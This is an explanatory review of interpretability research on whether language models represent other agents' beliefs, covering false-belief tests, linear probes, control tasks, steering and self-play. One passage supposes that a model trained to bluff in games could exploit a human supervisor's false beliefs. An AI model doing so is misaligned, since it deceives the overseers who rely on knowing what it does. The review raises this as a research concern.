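# Probing language models for representations of other agents' beliefs and intentions

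## Background: belief tests, probes and the two possible sources of a model of others

A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Keeping track of what each character thinks makes it easier to predict how a story continues. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, first by asking them questions and more recently by examining the numbers they compute internally, usually with a probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to those numbers. Psychologists call the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and researchers studying language models have borrowed both the name and the tests.

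In one test story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker who didn't hear the order replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and is too busy to notice it in the other. The test question is what she thinks is in the pitcher.

The story comes from BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) describe in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. Their template has slots for a character's desire, action and belief, an event that changes the world, and whether the character perceives the event. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers assembled 25 conditions from each result, for a total of 5,000 test items. The two versions of the Noor story differ only in the sentence about what she sees, so any difference between the answers has to come from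 that sentence. As a further control, some items replace the swap with an event that doesn't affect the milk, such as a musician starting to play.

The version in which Noor misses the swap is a *false-belief task*, a test in which a character holds a belief that the reader knows to be wrong. Wimmer and Perner introduced the task for children in 1983. In the best-known variant, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. A child who answers "the box" has reported their own belief instead of Sally's. Any such story therefore has two beliefs to track. The *protagonist belief* is what the main character believes (oat milk, if Noor missed the swap), and the *oracle belief* is what an all-knowing reader would believe (almond milk, whether or not Noor saw the swap).

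A model's answers alone are hard to interpret, because it can answer correctly from shallow word statistics or incorrectly despite carrying the right information. Ullman (2023), as recounted in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), took a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the character would no longer hold a false belief. Gandhi and colleagues read this kind of mistake more leniently, as an error about what a person can see through, and report that stating explicitly that the character can see through the object mitigated it in GPT-4. Newer systems do better, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. However, small changes of format still disrupt their performance,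 and models that correctly predict someone's mental state in words do not always act on that prediction.

### Reading a belief from activations

An *activation* is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. A layer is one of the network's successive processing steps. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and each head has its own activation.

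Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, paired each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and gave every pair two labels, one for whether the protagonist believes the statement and one for whether the oracle does. They ran the model on the pair, recorded each head's activation at the final token, and fitted a logistic regression:

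ŷ = σ(xW + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, W is a column of weights with one entry for each number in x, and b is a single number. The function σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1, so ŷ is the estimated probability that the statement is true for the chosen agent. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −(1/N) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], where y is the correct label (1 or 0) and N is the number of examples. This is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label without changing the model.

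Suppose each activation had only two entries, and the four combinations of story and statement produced the invented values below. The protagonist probe has W = (1, −1) and b = 0, and the oracle probe has W = (1, 1) and b = −2.

| Story | Statement | Activation x | Protagonist label | Protagonist probe | Oracle label | Oracle probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
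| Noor sees the swap | oat | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Noor misses the swap | almond | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Noor misses the swap | oat | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the protagonist probe computes 1×1 + 3×(−1) + 0 = −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12, which means Noor probably does not believe the pitcher holds almond milk. The oracle probe takes the same activation and computes 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, which gives 0.88. These probes have a loss of 0.13, whereas untrained probes with all weights at zero would output 0.5 everywhere and have a loss of 0.69.

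Neither entry of the activation is enough alone. The first entry is 1 in both bottom rows, though their labels differ, and the second entry is 1 in both top rows. The information lies in a direction, which is a weighted combination of entries, and one set of activations can hold two beliefs along two directions. The table also shows why the false-belief stories are needed. When Noor sees the swap, the protagonist and oracle labels are the same, so a probe that tracked only the real contents of the pitcher would appear to predict Noor's belief perfectly. Over all four rows, it would get the protagonist label right half the time, which is chance. In real models, Zhu and colleagues found heads that carry only the oracle's belief and a smaller group that carries both beliefs.

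Even a high probe accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work in which probes decoded a good deal of information from networks with random weights. It also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train a second probe on scrambled labels that it can only memorise. They call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*. Selectivity tends to be higher for linear probes than for more flexible ones, so a strong result from a flexible probe may reflect what the probe itself learned. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, although they may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

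### Steering and patching

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether its output changes. Adding 2 × (1, −1) to the third row of the table, (1, 3), gives (3, 1), which raises the protagonist probe's output from 0.12 to 0.88. The oracle probe stays at 0.88 because the two directions happen to be at right angles, which need not be true in real models. The change in the protagonist probe's output follows from arithmetic, but the language model, continuing from the altered activation, may not answer that Noor expects almond milk. A steering experiment tests whether it does. The direction does not have to come from a probe. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) traces an early method to Turner and colleagues, who took the difference between activations on two opposing prompts, and a steadier one to Rimsky and colleagues, who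 averaged such differences over many examples. Altering activations can degrade a model's fluency or reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues scale the size of the change to the normal spread of activations along the direction. They also repeat the experiment with random directions to check that the effect does not come from disturbance alone.

*Activation patching* means replacing activations in one run with those from another, to find which ones carry a piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The experimenter then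 repeats the swap across layers and positions. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results, because if two components each suffice alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, although both carry the information. Patching can also detect only information that differs between the two prompts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, patched activations in a model reading stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and this changed which drink the model named as a character's belief.

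### Learned from text or learned from play

Probes, steering and patching all work on an existing model. How that model came to represent other agents depends on its training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of mostly human text, which produces a *base model*. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an *instruction-tuned model*, which answers questions as an assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. *Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which a model plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. It produced the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied self-play to language models, using two-player text-based games in which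 one side's gain is the other's loss. In those experiments, training against fixed opponents failed, while self-play kept producing improvement because the opponent grew stronger along with the learner.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to expect a model of people to emerge from pretraining alone. Whoever wrote a training document had beliefs and desires, formed an intention to communicate something, and chose words accordingly. The model receives only the words, but the opening of a document is evidence about the author's beliefs and aims, which constrain what follows. In Andreas's example, a text begins by asserting that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a predictor has to guess what else someone with this false and rare belief would believe. The same reasoning extends to the people a text describes. In *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks,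 Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on the difference between what Linda and David know.

Andreas also tested the argument on a small synthetic dataset, an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token then recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles, although the training articles weren't labeled by author type. When Andreas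 set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the propositions it generated were A-type.

The encyclopedia makes author type by far the most useful hidden variable, and ordinary text is much messier. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of an agent's state, and concedes that a purely syntactic account of their predictions might still be found. Behavioural results from real models fit this limited claim. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models, both base and instruction-tuned, 192 short passages in which one character moves an object with or without another's knowledge. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the end of a sentence like "John thinks the book is in the...". In 14 of the 41, the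 probabilities shifted reliably with what the character knew. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for people, and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. These models are small by current standards, so the gap to human performance matters less here than the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the top performers alongside its instruction-tuned versions, and any sensitivity it has to what characters know comes from learning to predict text. Across the sample, only the number of parameters predicted accuracy, and instruction tuning had no significant effect.

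Competitive games create a different incentive to model others. A player who can anticipate an opponent's next move, or tell what the opponent has not seen, wins more often, so reinforcement learning can reward an *opponent model*, meaning whatever a player represents about another player's strategy, beliefs or goals. Marks and colleagues point out that randomly initialised networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by reinforcement learning without human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without training on text. They also cite small pretrained models that seem to have gained new abilities when trained on hard chess puzzles, which counts against the common view that later training only brings out abilities learned in pretraining.

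A language model that goes through pretraining and then self-play could therefore draw on either source. Here, *inherited* means present before competitive training, including anything instruction tuning contributed, and *acquired* means produced by competitive training. Mixtures seem likely in language models, because the opponent at the start of self-play has also been trained on human text and plays somewhat as a person might. A model of the opponent learned from those early games would partly describe people too, at least until further training moves both players away from human habits.

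The source matters once the opponent is no longer a copy of the model. Suppose developers train a language model by self-play on bluffing or bargaining games and then set it to work under a human supervisor. If its skill relies on an inherited model of people, it already has the representations it needs to track what the supervisor knows and hasn't noticed, and a habit of exploiting an opponent's false beliefs could easily transfer to the supervisor. If the skill relies on an opponent model acquired in play, the habit's transfer depends on whether that opponent model carries over to people, and it may not.

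Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a reason to doubt that self-play produces an accurate model of people. They trained agents, with no language pretraining, on a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soup. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a model that imitated human players. Agents trained with a separate imitation model did much better with that same test partner. The pattern also appeared with real people, though less strongly. Competition can hide this problem, as the paper illustrates with a zero-sum game in which the agent expects to score 3 against a perfect opponent but scores 7 when a human blunders. In the cooperative version, it expects to score 8 with a perfect partner but scores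 1 when the partner makes a mistake. An agent can therefore win against people while its model of them is wrong, and its win rate will not reveal the error. Because the study measured scores, it does not show what the agents represented about their partners. It also provides little evidence about a language model that already has a model of people before self-play begins.

### Decodable, used, produced by training

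Evidence on these questions comes at three levels, and a result at one level does not establish the next. Noor's belief is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations better than suitable controls can. Decoding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can encode information that its training never rewarded. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which models learned a task where a linguistic property was useless, yet probes could still read that property from their activations.

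The belief is *used* if the model's answers depend on it, and showing this requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov also reviews, removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes detected accurately did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. A representation can be both detectable and used, however. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

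Neither result shows whether a given stage of training produced the representation. Even if a probe can decode an opponent's intentions from a model after self-play, and steering changes the model's moves, the model could have learned the representation entirely from text or entirely in self-play. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in training. Two kinds of probe can be used for this comparison. A *frozen probe* is fitted on one checkpoint and applied to another without refitting. A *refitted probe* is trained afresh on the activations of the checkpoint being tested. If training has moved the representation of Noor's belief to a new direction, the frozen probe fails, but the refitted probe can still decode the belief as well as before.

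## Decoding characters' beliefs from stories

Later work on this question builds on an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model each story and statement without a question, fitted a protagonist probe and an oracle probe to every attention head, and measured each probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

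Many heads outside the first few layers predicted the oracle's belief well, and those in the middle layers did best. Most heads did no better than guessing on the protagonist's belief, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. That figure is probably slightly too high, because choosing the best of many heads on one division of the data favors heads that did well partly by luck. When the fitting was repeated on 100 random divisions, the best head averaged 78.3% and the tenth best 76.5%, and all ten were in the same layer. The ten best heads for the oracle's belief averaged between 97.1% and 97.8%.

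They also fitted a four-way probe to each head, with one column of weights for each combination of labels: true for both the protagonist and the oracle (the all-knowing reader), for neither, for only the protagonist, or for only the oracle. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, where chance is 25%, with 84.0% on true-belief stories and 75.3% on false-belief stories. A single head can carry enough information to tell whether the protagonist and the oracle agree. The researchers later got their most effective steering direction from the weights for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle".

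### Why the oracle's belief is easier to decode

The gap of about 20 points between the two beliefs comes partly from the design of the test items. In both versions of the Noor story, the statement about almond milk is true for the oracle and the statement about oat milk is false. A probe can therefore predict the oracle label without any information about what Noor saw, and it may not need much about the rest of the story either. The event in a BigToM story often spoils the protagonist's plan. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, a monkey eats the ripe mangoes, a wave damages the coral, a cat crushes the tomatoes and a cold night wilts the flowers. The statement that fits the changed world is the one that describes the bad outcome, so a probe can identify it from its wording alone.

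This bears on a surprising result from a follow-up study, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025), which decoded the oracle's belief with 95% accuracy from Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers and 70 million parameters. Such a small model seems unlikely to follow the plot as an all-knowing reader would. A probe could also score well by detecting bad news, or a match between the statement and the last state of affairs in the story. We can't tell from the accuracy alone which explanation is right. Fitting a probe to the statements with the stories removed would show how much the statements' wording contributes to the accuracy.

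Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, show that a weak model can score well on questions about beliefs by relying on a shallow cue. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The model was right 94% of the time when the passage mentioned only one colour, which it could simply repeat. Accuracy fell to 28% when the passage mentioned two colours, well below the 50% expected from picking one of them at random.

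The protagonist label is better protected against such cues. The statement about almond milk matches Noor's belief in one version and not in the other, so neither the statement's wording nor the sentence about what she sees predicts the label on its own, but the two together do. Let *a* be 1 if the statement describes the pitcher after the swap and 0 if it describes the pitcher before. Let *s* be 1 if Noor sees the swap and 0 if she misses it. The statement matches her belief exactly when *a* and *s* are equal.

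Now suppose an activation records *a* and *s* separately and holds nothing else of use. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂s + b and answers "true" when the total is positive. To be right in all four cases it needs:

- b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, for the two cases in which the statement matches her belief
- w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, for the two cases in which it does not

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These cannot both be true, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Accuracy above 75% is therefore evidence that the model itself has combined the two facts.

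Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the baseline in their significance tests, and all ten of the best protagonist heads passed. The margin is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% for the best head. That interval describes variation between divisions of the same stories, so it may understate how much the result would change with new stories. They also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which scored higher overall, and inferred that some belief information has a more complex structure. But such a probe can combine *a* and *s* itself, so its higher score does not show that the model had already combined them.

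A model could also combine the two facts without representing anything about minds. The false-belief stories end with a sentence such as "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk", and a rule that reverses the answer after "not" would work. Results on a second dataset, ToMi, count against a rule that simple. In ToMi stories, characters walk in and out of rooms while others move objects, and the reader has to infer which moves each character missed. Zhu and colleagues fitted probes to these stories, and again the probes on most heads predicted the oracle's belief, while those on a few middle-layer heads predicted the protagonist's. The accuracy of the four-way probes across heads correlated at 0.86 between the two datasets, although the directions they found were only moderately similar.

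*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison from psychology. It pairs false-belief stories with control stories about objects that misrepresent the world, such as a printed bus schedule still in circulation after the agency has changed the departure time. If the model used the same activations for the bus schedule as for Tom, who doesn't know that his keys have moved, it would be tracking outdated information in general, including characters' false beliefs.

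*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B with questions about what one character thinks another thinks, and sorts the questions by the shortcuts that could answer them. It counts a question as solvable by shortcut if the right answer is also the actual state of the world, the belief of the outermost or innermost character, or the answer to a shorter version of the question. By that standard, every true-belief story in BigToM is solvable by shortcut because the protagonist's belief matches the facts, so accuracy on false-belief stories matters most. Zhu's best protagonist head had an accuracy of 76.2% on false-belief stories and 80.7% on true-belief stories, while another of the top ten had 70.5% on false-belief stories and 82.9% on true-belief stories.

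### Base models and instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-7B-Chat, with similar results. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues pointed out in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024) that these two models were the same size and both instruction-tuned. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues therefore does not show how much of the protagonist representation comes from pretraining alone.

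Bortoletto and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with 12 models. The eight base models were five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and three of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion. The other four were the chat versions of the three Llama-2 models and an instruction-tuned Pythia-6.9B. The researchers kept the BigToM stories but fitted one probe per layer, on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer's components add their outputs. A probe on the residual stream can draw on several heads at once, so its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a probe on one head.

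In both families, probes could decode the oracle's belief from almost the first layers, while the protagonist's belief became decodable in the middle layers, with accuracy that improved with model size. *CoSToM* (2026), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, instead found most information about mental states in the earliest layers. The two findings are compatible if early layers hold the separate components of a belief and the middle layers combine them.

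Bortoletto and colleagues report that probes decode the protagonist's beliefs with around 80% accuracy for Llama-2-13B and around 60% for Pythia-12B. They attribute the gap to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as many tokens. Their plots of each model's best layer suggest that the 80% figure better fits the chat version of Llama-2-13B, and that the base model is in the low 70s. In the same plots, base Llama-2-70B reaches the high 80s.

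Instruction tuning raised protagonist accuracy by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B and up to 26 in Pythia-6.9B. Comparing the best layer of each Llama-2 base model with the best layer of its chat version gives smaller gains, which shrink as the models grow:

| Llama-2 size | Gain in best protagonist accuracy from tuning |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 20.0 points |
| 13 billion | 11.2 points |
| 70 billion | 5.0 points |

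The researchers fit a logarithmic curve to the accuracies of the base Llama-2 models and a straight line to those of the chat models. Each group has only three models, so both fits are weak evidence about larger models.

Only the base-model results bear on the question of inheritance, and they are weaker evidence than the headline result suggests. Base Llama-2-70B is the only base model that scores clearly above the 75% that two facts could explain without being combined. Contamination is also harder to rule out for Llama-2, because it came out after BigToM. The researchers are confident that Pythia's public training data does not include the test stories, but the Pythia models are weaker.

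Behavioural evidence strengthens the case for pretraining. Steele and colleagues worked mostly with base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families. In a typical passage, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers randomised the order of the two painters, so a model that repeats the last colour is right only half the time. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task whichever painter came last, and three with about 3 billion did not. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter came last.

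The large effect of tuning on probes seems to conflict with the finding by Trott and colleagues that instruction tuning had no significant effect on how well models completed belief sentences. Perhaps tuning changes when a model evaluates a statement more than what it can infer about a character. A base model that reads "Belief: the milk pitcher contains almond milk" is only predicting the next text, which gives it little reason to evaluate the statement by the final token. A model tuned to answer questions may do so by default. Steele and colleagues saw something similar in their base models, which tended to repeat the last colour mentioned when asked for an object's real colour. A few worked examples in the prompt corrected this without changing the weights. But tuning may also improve inference, since they report that the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B is more reliable at deriving a belief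 from what a character saw.

Instruction tuning can also distort measurements of what self-play adds. If researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model after self-play with its original base model, a 20-point improvement could be entirely due to instruction tuning. To measure the effect of self-play, they would have to compare the model with the checkpoint from which self-play began.

### What the control experiments rule out

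Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the selectivity of probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on scrambled ones. To create the scrambled version, which they call a control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, but a probe that has learned that "cat" is tagged as an adverb can label "cat" correctly in a new sentence if it can recognise the word.

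On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, which have no grammatical meaning. The gap between the two scores, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Ranking sets of activations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. A small change in probe accuracy between two checkpoints could be misleading in the same way.

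Bortoletto and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's method, but their version lacks its essential feature, which is that a probe can succeed on the test data by memorising. They shuffled the protagonist labels across all pairs of story and statement, then trained and tested new probes, which scored about 50%. Since every pair has its own random label, nothing learned from one pair helps with another, and even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score about 50% on new pairs. The result is a check against mistakes in the evaluation, such as labels leaking into the test data, but it doesn't show that the probes are unable to memorise. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would give all versions of one story the same random label and put some versions in the test set, so that a probe could succeed by recognising the story.

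*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this stricter kind. Its probes take activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether patching them into another run will restore the right answer. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. The equivalent control for BigToM would shuffle labels among items whose statements describe the same side of the event. This would not change the oracle labels, because the statement alone determines them and all those items already have the same one.

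*Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a method that reads information out of a model through prompts, and questions how control tasks are interpreted. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggest the opposite. The paper argues that the probe may not be solely responsible for success on random labels. If some activations make individual words easier to recognise, they also make random labels easier to learn, so the control score depends partly on the model.

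The second control in the Bortoletto study does limit memorisation. The researchers projected the activations onto their *principal components*, the directions along which they vary most, and kept only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. A probe on 100 components has 100 weights plus a constant, compared with 8,192 weights for the full residual stream of Llama-2-70B. Probes on a reduced set of components generally recovered most of the original accuracy, so decoding the protagonist's belief does not require a probe with thousands of weights.

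Neither control rules out a cue that correlates with the label. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the target property. The oracle label in BigToM is a counterexample, because a probe that detects bad news in the statement would fail on shuffled labels, succeed with few components and show high selectivity, without decoding anything about an all-knowing observer.

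In these results, probes for the protagonist's belief often did worse than guessing in the early layers, and those on the smallest base Pythia models stayed well below 50% accuracy even at the best layer. Bortoletto and colleagues say the code that Zhu's group published replaces below-chance accuracies with 50%. They kept these values and attributed them to overfitting, because probes on Llama-2-7B-chat returned to chance when trained for fewer than ten steps. But overfitting to noise would normally leave a probe near 50%, not far below it.

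The algebra of *a* and *s* suggests a more specific cause. If a linear probe is fitted to activations that represent *a* and *s* separately and is right on three of the four combinations, it must be wrong on the fourth. So if three versions of a story were in the training data and the fourth was in the test data, the probe would tend to fail on the fourth. Accuracy well below 50% would then be a sign that the model represents both facts but has not combined them, and rounding it up to 50% would hide this.

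### Sensitivity to the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt in four ways that did not alter the facts of the story. The first change inserted ten random tokens before the statement, and the second added an irrelevant statement after it, such as "The water valve is closed". The third opened the statement with "In the end", to make clear which moment it referred to. The fourth added a sentence to the story giving the protagonist's initial belief, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk. The researchers expected the first two changes to hurt and the last two to help.

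Of the four changes, only the initial belief helped. The other three generally lowered accuracy on the protagonist's belief, and the irrelevant statement lowered it in every model. Accuracy on the oracle's belief stayed at around 95% or higher. The researchers conclude that models represent the all-knowing view robustly, but that their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

The four changes are not equally strong evidence of brittleness. Adding the irrelevant statement means that the probe reads the activation at the end of a sentence about a water valve, where the model does not need to encode its judgment about the milk. Steele and colleagues found that their models retrieved a character's belief from earlier text when a question required it, instead of representing it continuously. A drop in accuracy at the final token could therefore mean that the information was elsewhere.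 The gain from stating the initial belief is also ambiguous, because in a false-belief story the added sentence is almost identical to the correct statement, and a probe could benefit from the repetition. The random tokens are the strongest evidence, because accuracy falls even though the statement and its final token are unchanged.

The wording of the test can change the result. Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". A probe fitted with only one wording may partly measure the effect of that wording, which is a reason to test each checkpoint with several prompts.

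### Whether the probes read beliefs

Zhu and colleagues interpret the oracle probe as reading the model's own belief, and their paper's title refers to beliefs of "self and others". *Agentic Large Language Models* likewise treats the two probes as evidence that models distinguish themselves from other people. The labels do not establish this, because the oracle label records what is true in the story, which a model could track without holding any view of its own. In Bortoletto and colleagues' sample prompts, the statement reads "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk". A model with an opinion about that sentence would agree with the protagonist label, because the sentence is true if Noor holds that belief, whatever is in the pitcher. Separating the model's own view from what is true in the story would require different material, such as a narrator who asserts something the model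 has learned is false.

Some researchers object to any use of the word "belief" for language models, arguing that the models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model could come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether any model does this as an empirical question and accept that the answer may be no.

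They recommend looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour work poorly on language models. An economist can infer which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which one pays them a dollar. A language model cannot receive the dollar and may have no preference for getting it. Other researchers still use behaviour, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing something if it consistently gives answers that fit that belief. It also measures how accurate and logically coherent the answers are. Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version were indistinguishable by these measures.

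More recent behavioural evidence is stronger than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. One was the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. The model read a transcript from an ordinary player's point of view, then estimated the chance that a given player was the werewolf, decided whether to vote that player out, and accepted or refused bets on it. The researchers tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of these answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed

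logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

so that the chance of "yes" rises steadily with *z*, with α and β fitted for each question. They inferred *z* from some answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of comparable cases correctly, and weaker models were much less predictable.

This supports attributing beliefs to capable models to predict what they do, though it concerns the model's own belief about who the werewolf is, not its view of what another player believes. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether the belief belongs to the base model, the model in one particular conversation, or a persona that it adopts. When they let a model reason for a while and then questioned separate continuations, they found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully along the way. They conclude that it is sometimes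 useful to attribute beliefs to one conversation and not to the model as a whole.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They intended the conditions for a model's own beliefs about what is true, but the conditions also apply to Noor's belief if accuracy means matching what she thinks.

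Their own earlier work shows that accuracy alone is weak evidence. They re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that were meant to detect whether a model represented statements as true. The probes had been trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained a negation. On a set of common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had relied on something that coincided with truth in the original data, as bad news coincides with the oracle label in BigToM.

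To be coherent, decoded beliefs must stay the same when a statement is reworded and must be consistent across related statements. The effect of ten random tokens is evidence against the coherence of the protagonist representation. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests that a model's beliefs may come from several internal heuristics that sometimes disagree, which could explain this effect. It proposes fitting several probes at once and treating persistent disagreement among them as a sign that the model may have no belief on the matter.

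Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity for truth, since Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. The result for characters' beliefs is comparable, since the same heads are useful in both BigToM and ToMi but the directions are only moderately similar. Steele and colleagues claim only to have located what controls the model's answers, and decline to say whether it meets any of these conditions. Their claim bears on the fourth condition, use, which requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Only interventions can test this condition.

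## Changing belief representations and tracing how they are used

A language model could represent Noor's belief in its activations and still not use it when answering a question about her. To test this, Zhu and colleagues altered some of the attention heads they had probed and checked whether the model's answers changed. Each BigToM question had two options, such as that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or that she believes it contains almond milk, and a program graded the model's choice.

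### Steering along probe directions

The method, *inference-time intervention*, comes from work by Li and colleagues on making models answer more truthfully. It has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe to every attention head and rank the heads by accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Select the K most accurate heads. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, K was 16, out of 1,024 heads.
3. For each selected head, take the probe's weights as a direction θ and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.
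4. While the model writes its answer, add α × σ × θ to the output of each selected head at every new token.

The number α sets the strength. With α = 3, an activation moves three standard deviations along the direction. One layer then computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + ασₕθₕ)

where xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Pₕ maps it into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ brings in information from other tokens, and Qₕ maps the result back. Only the last term is new, and it is zero for heads outside the selection.

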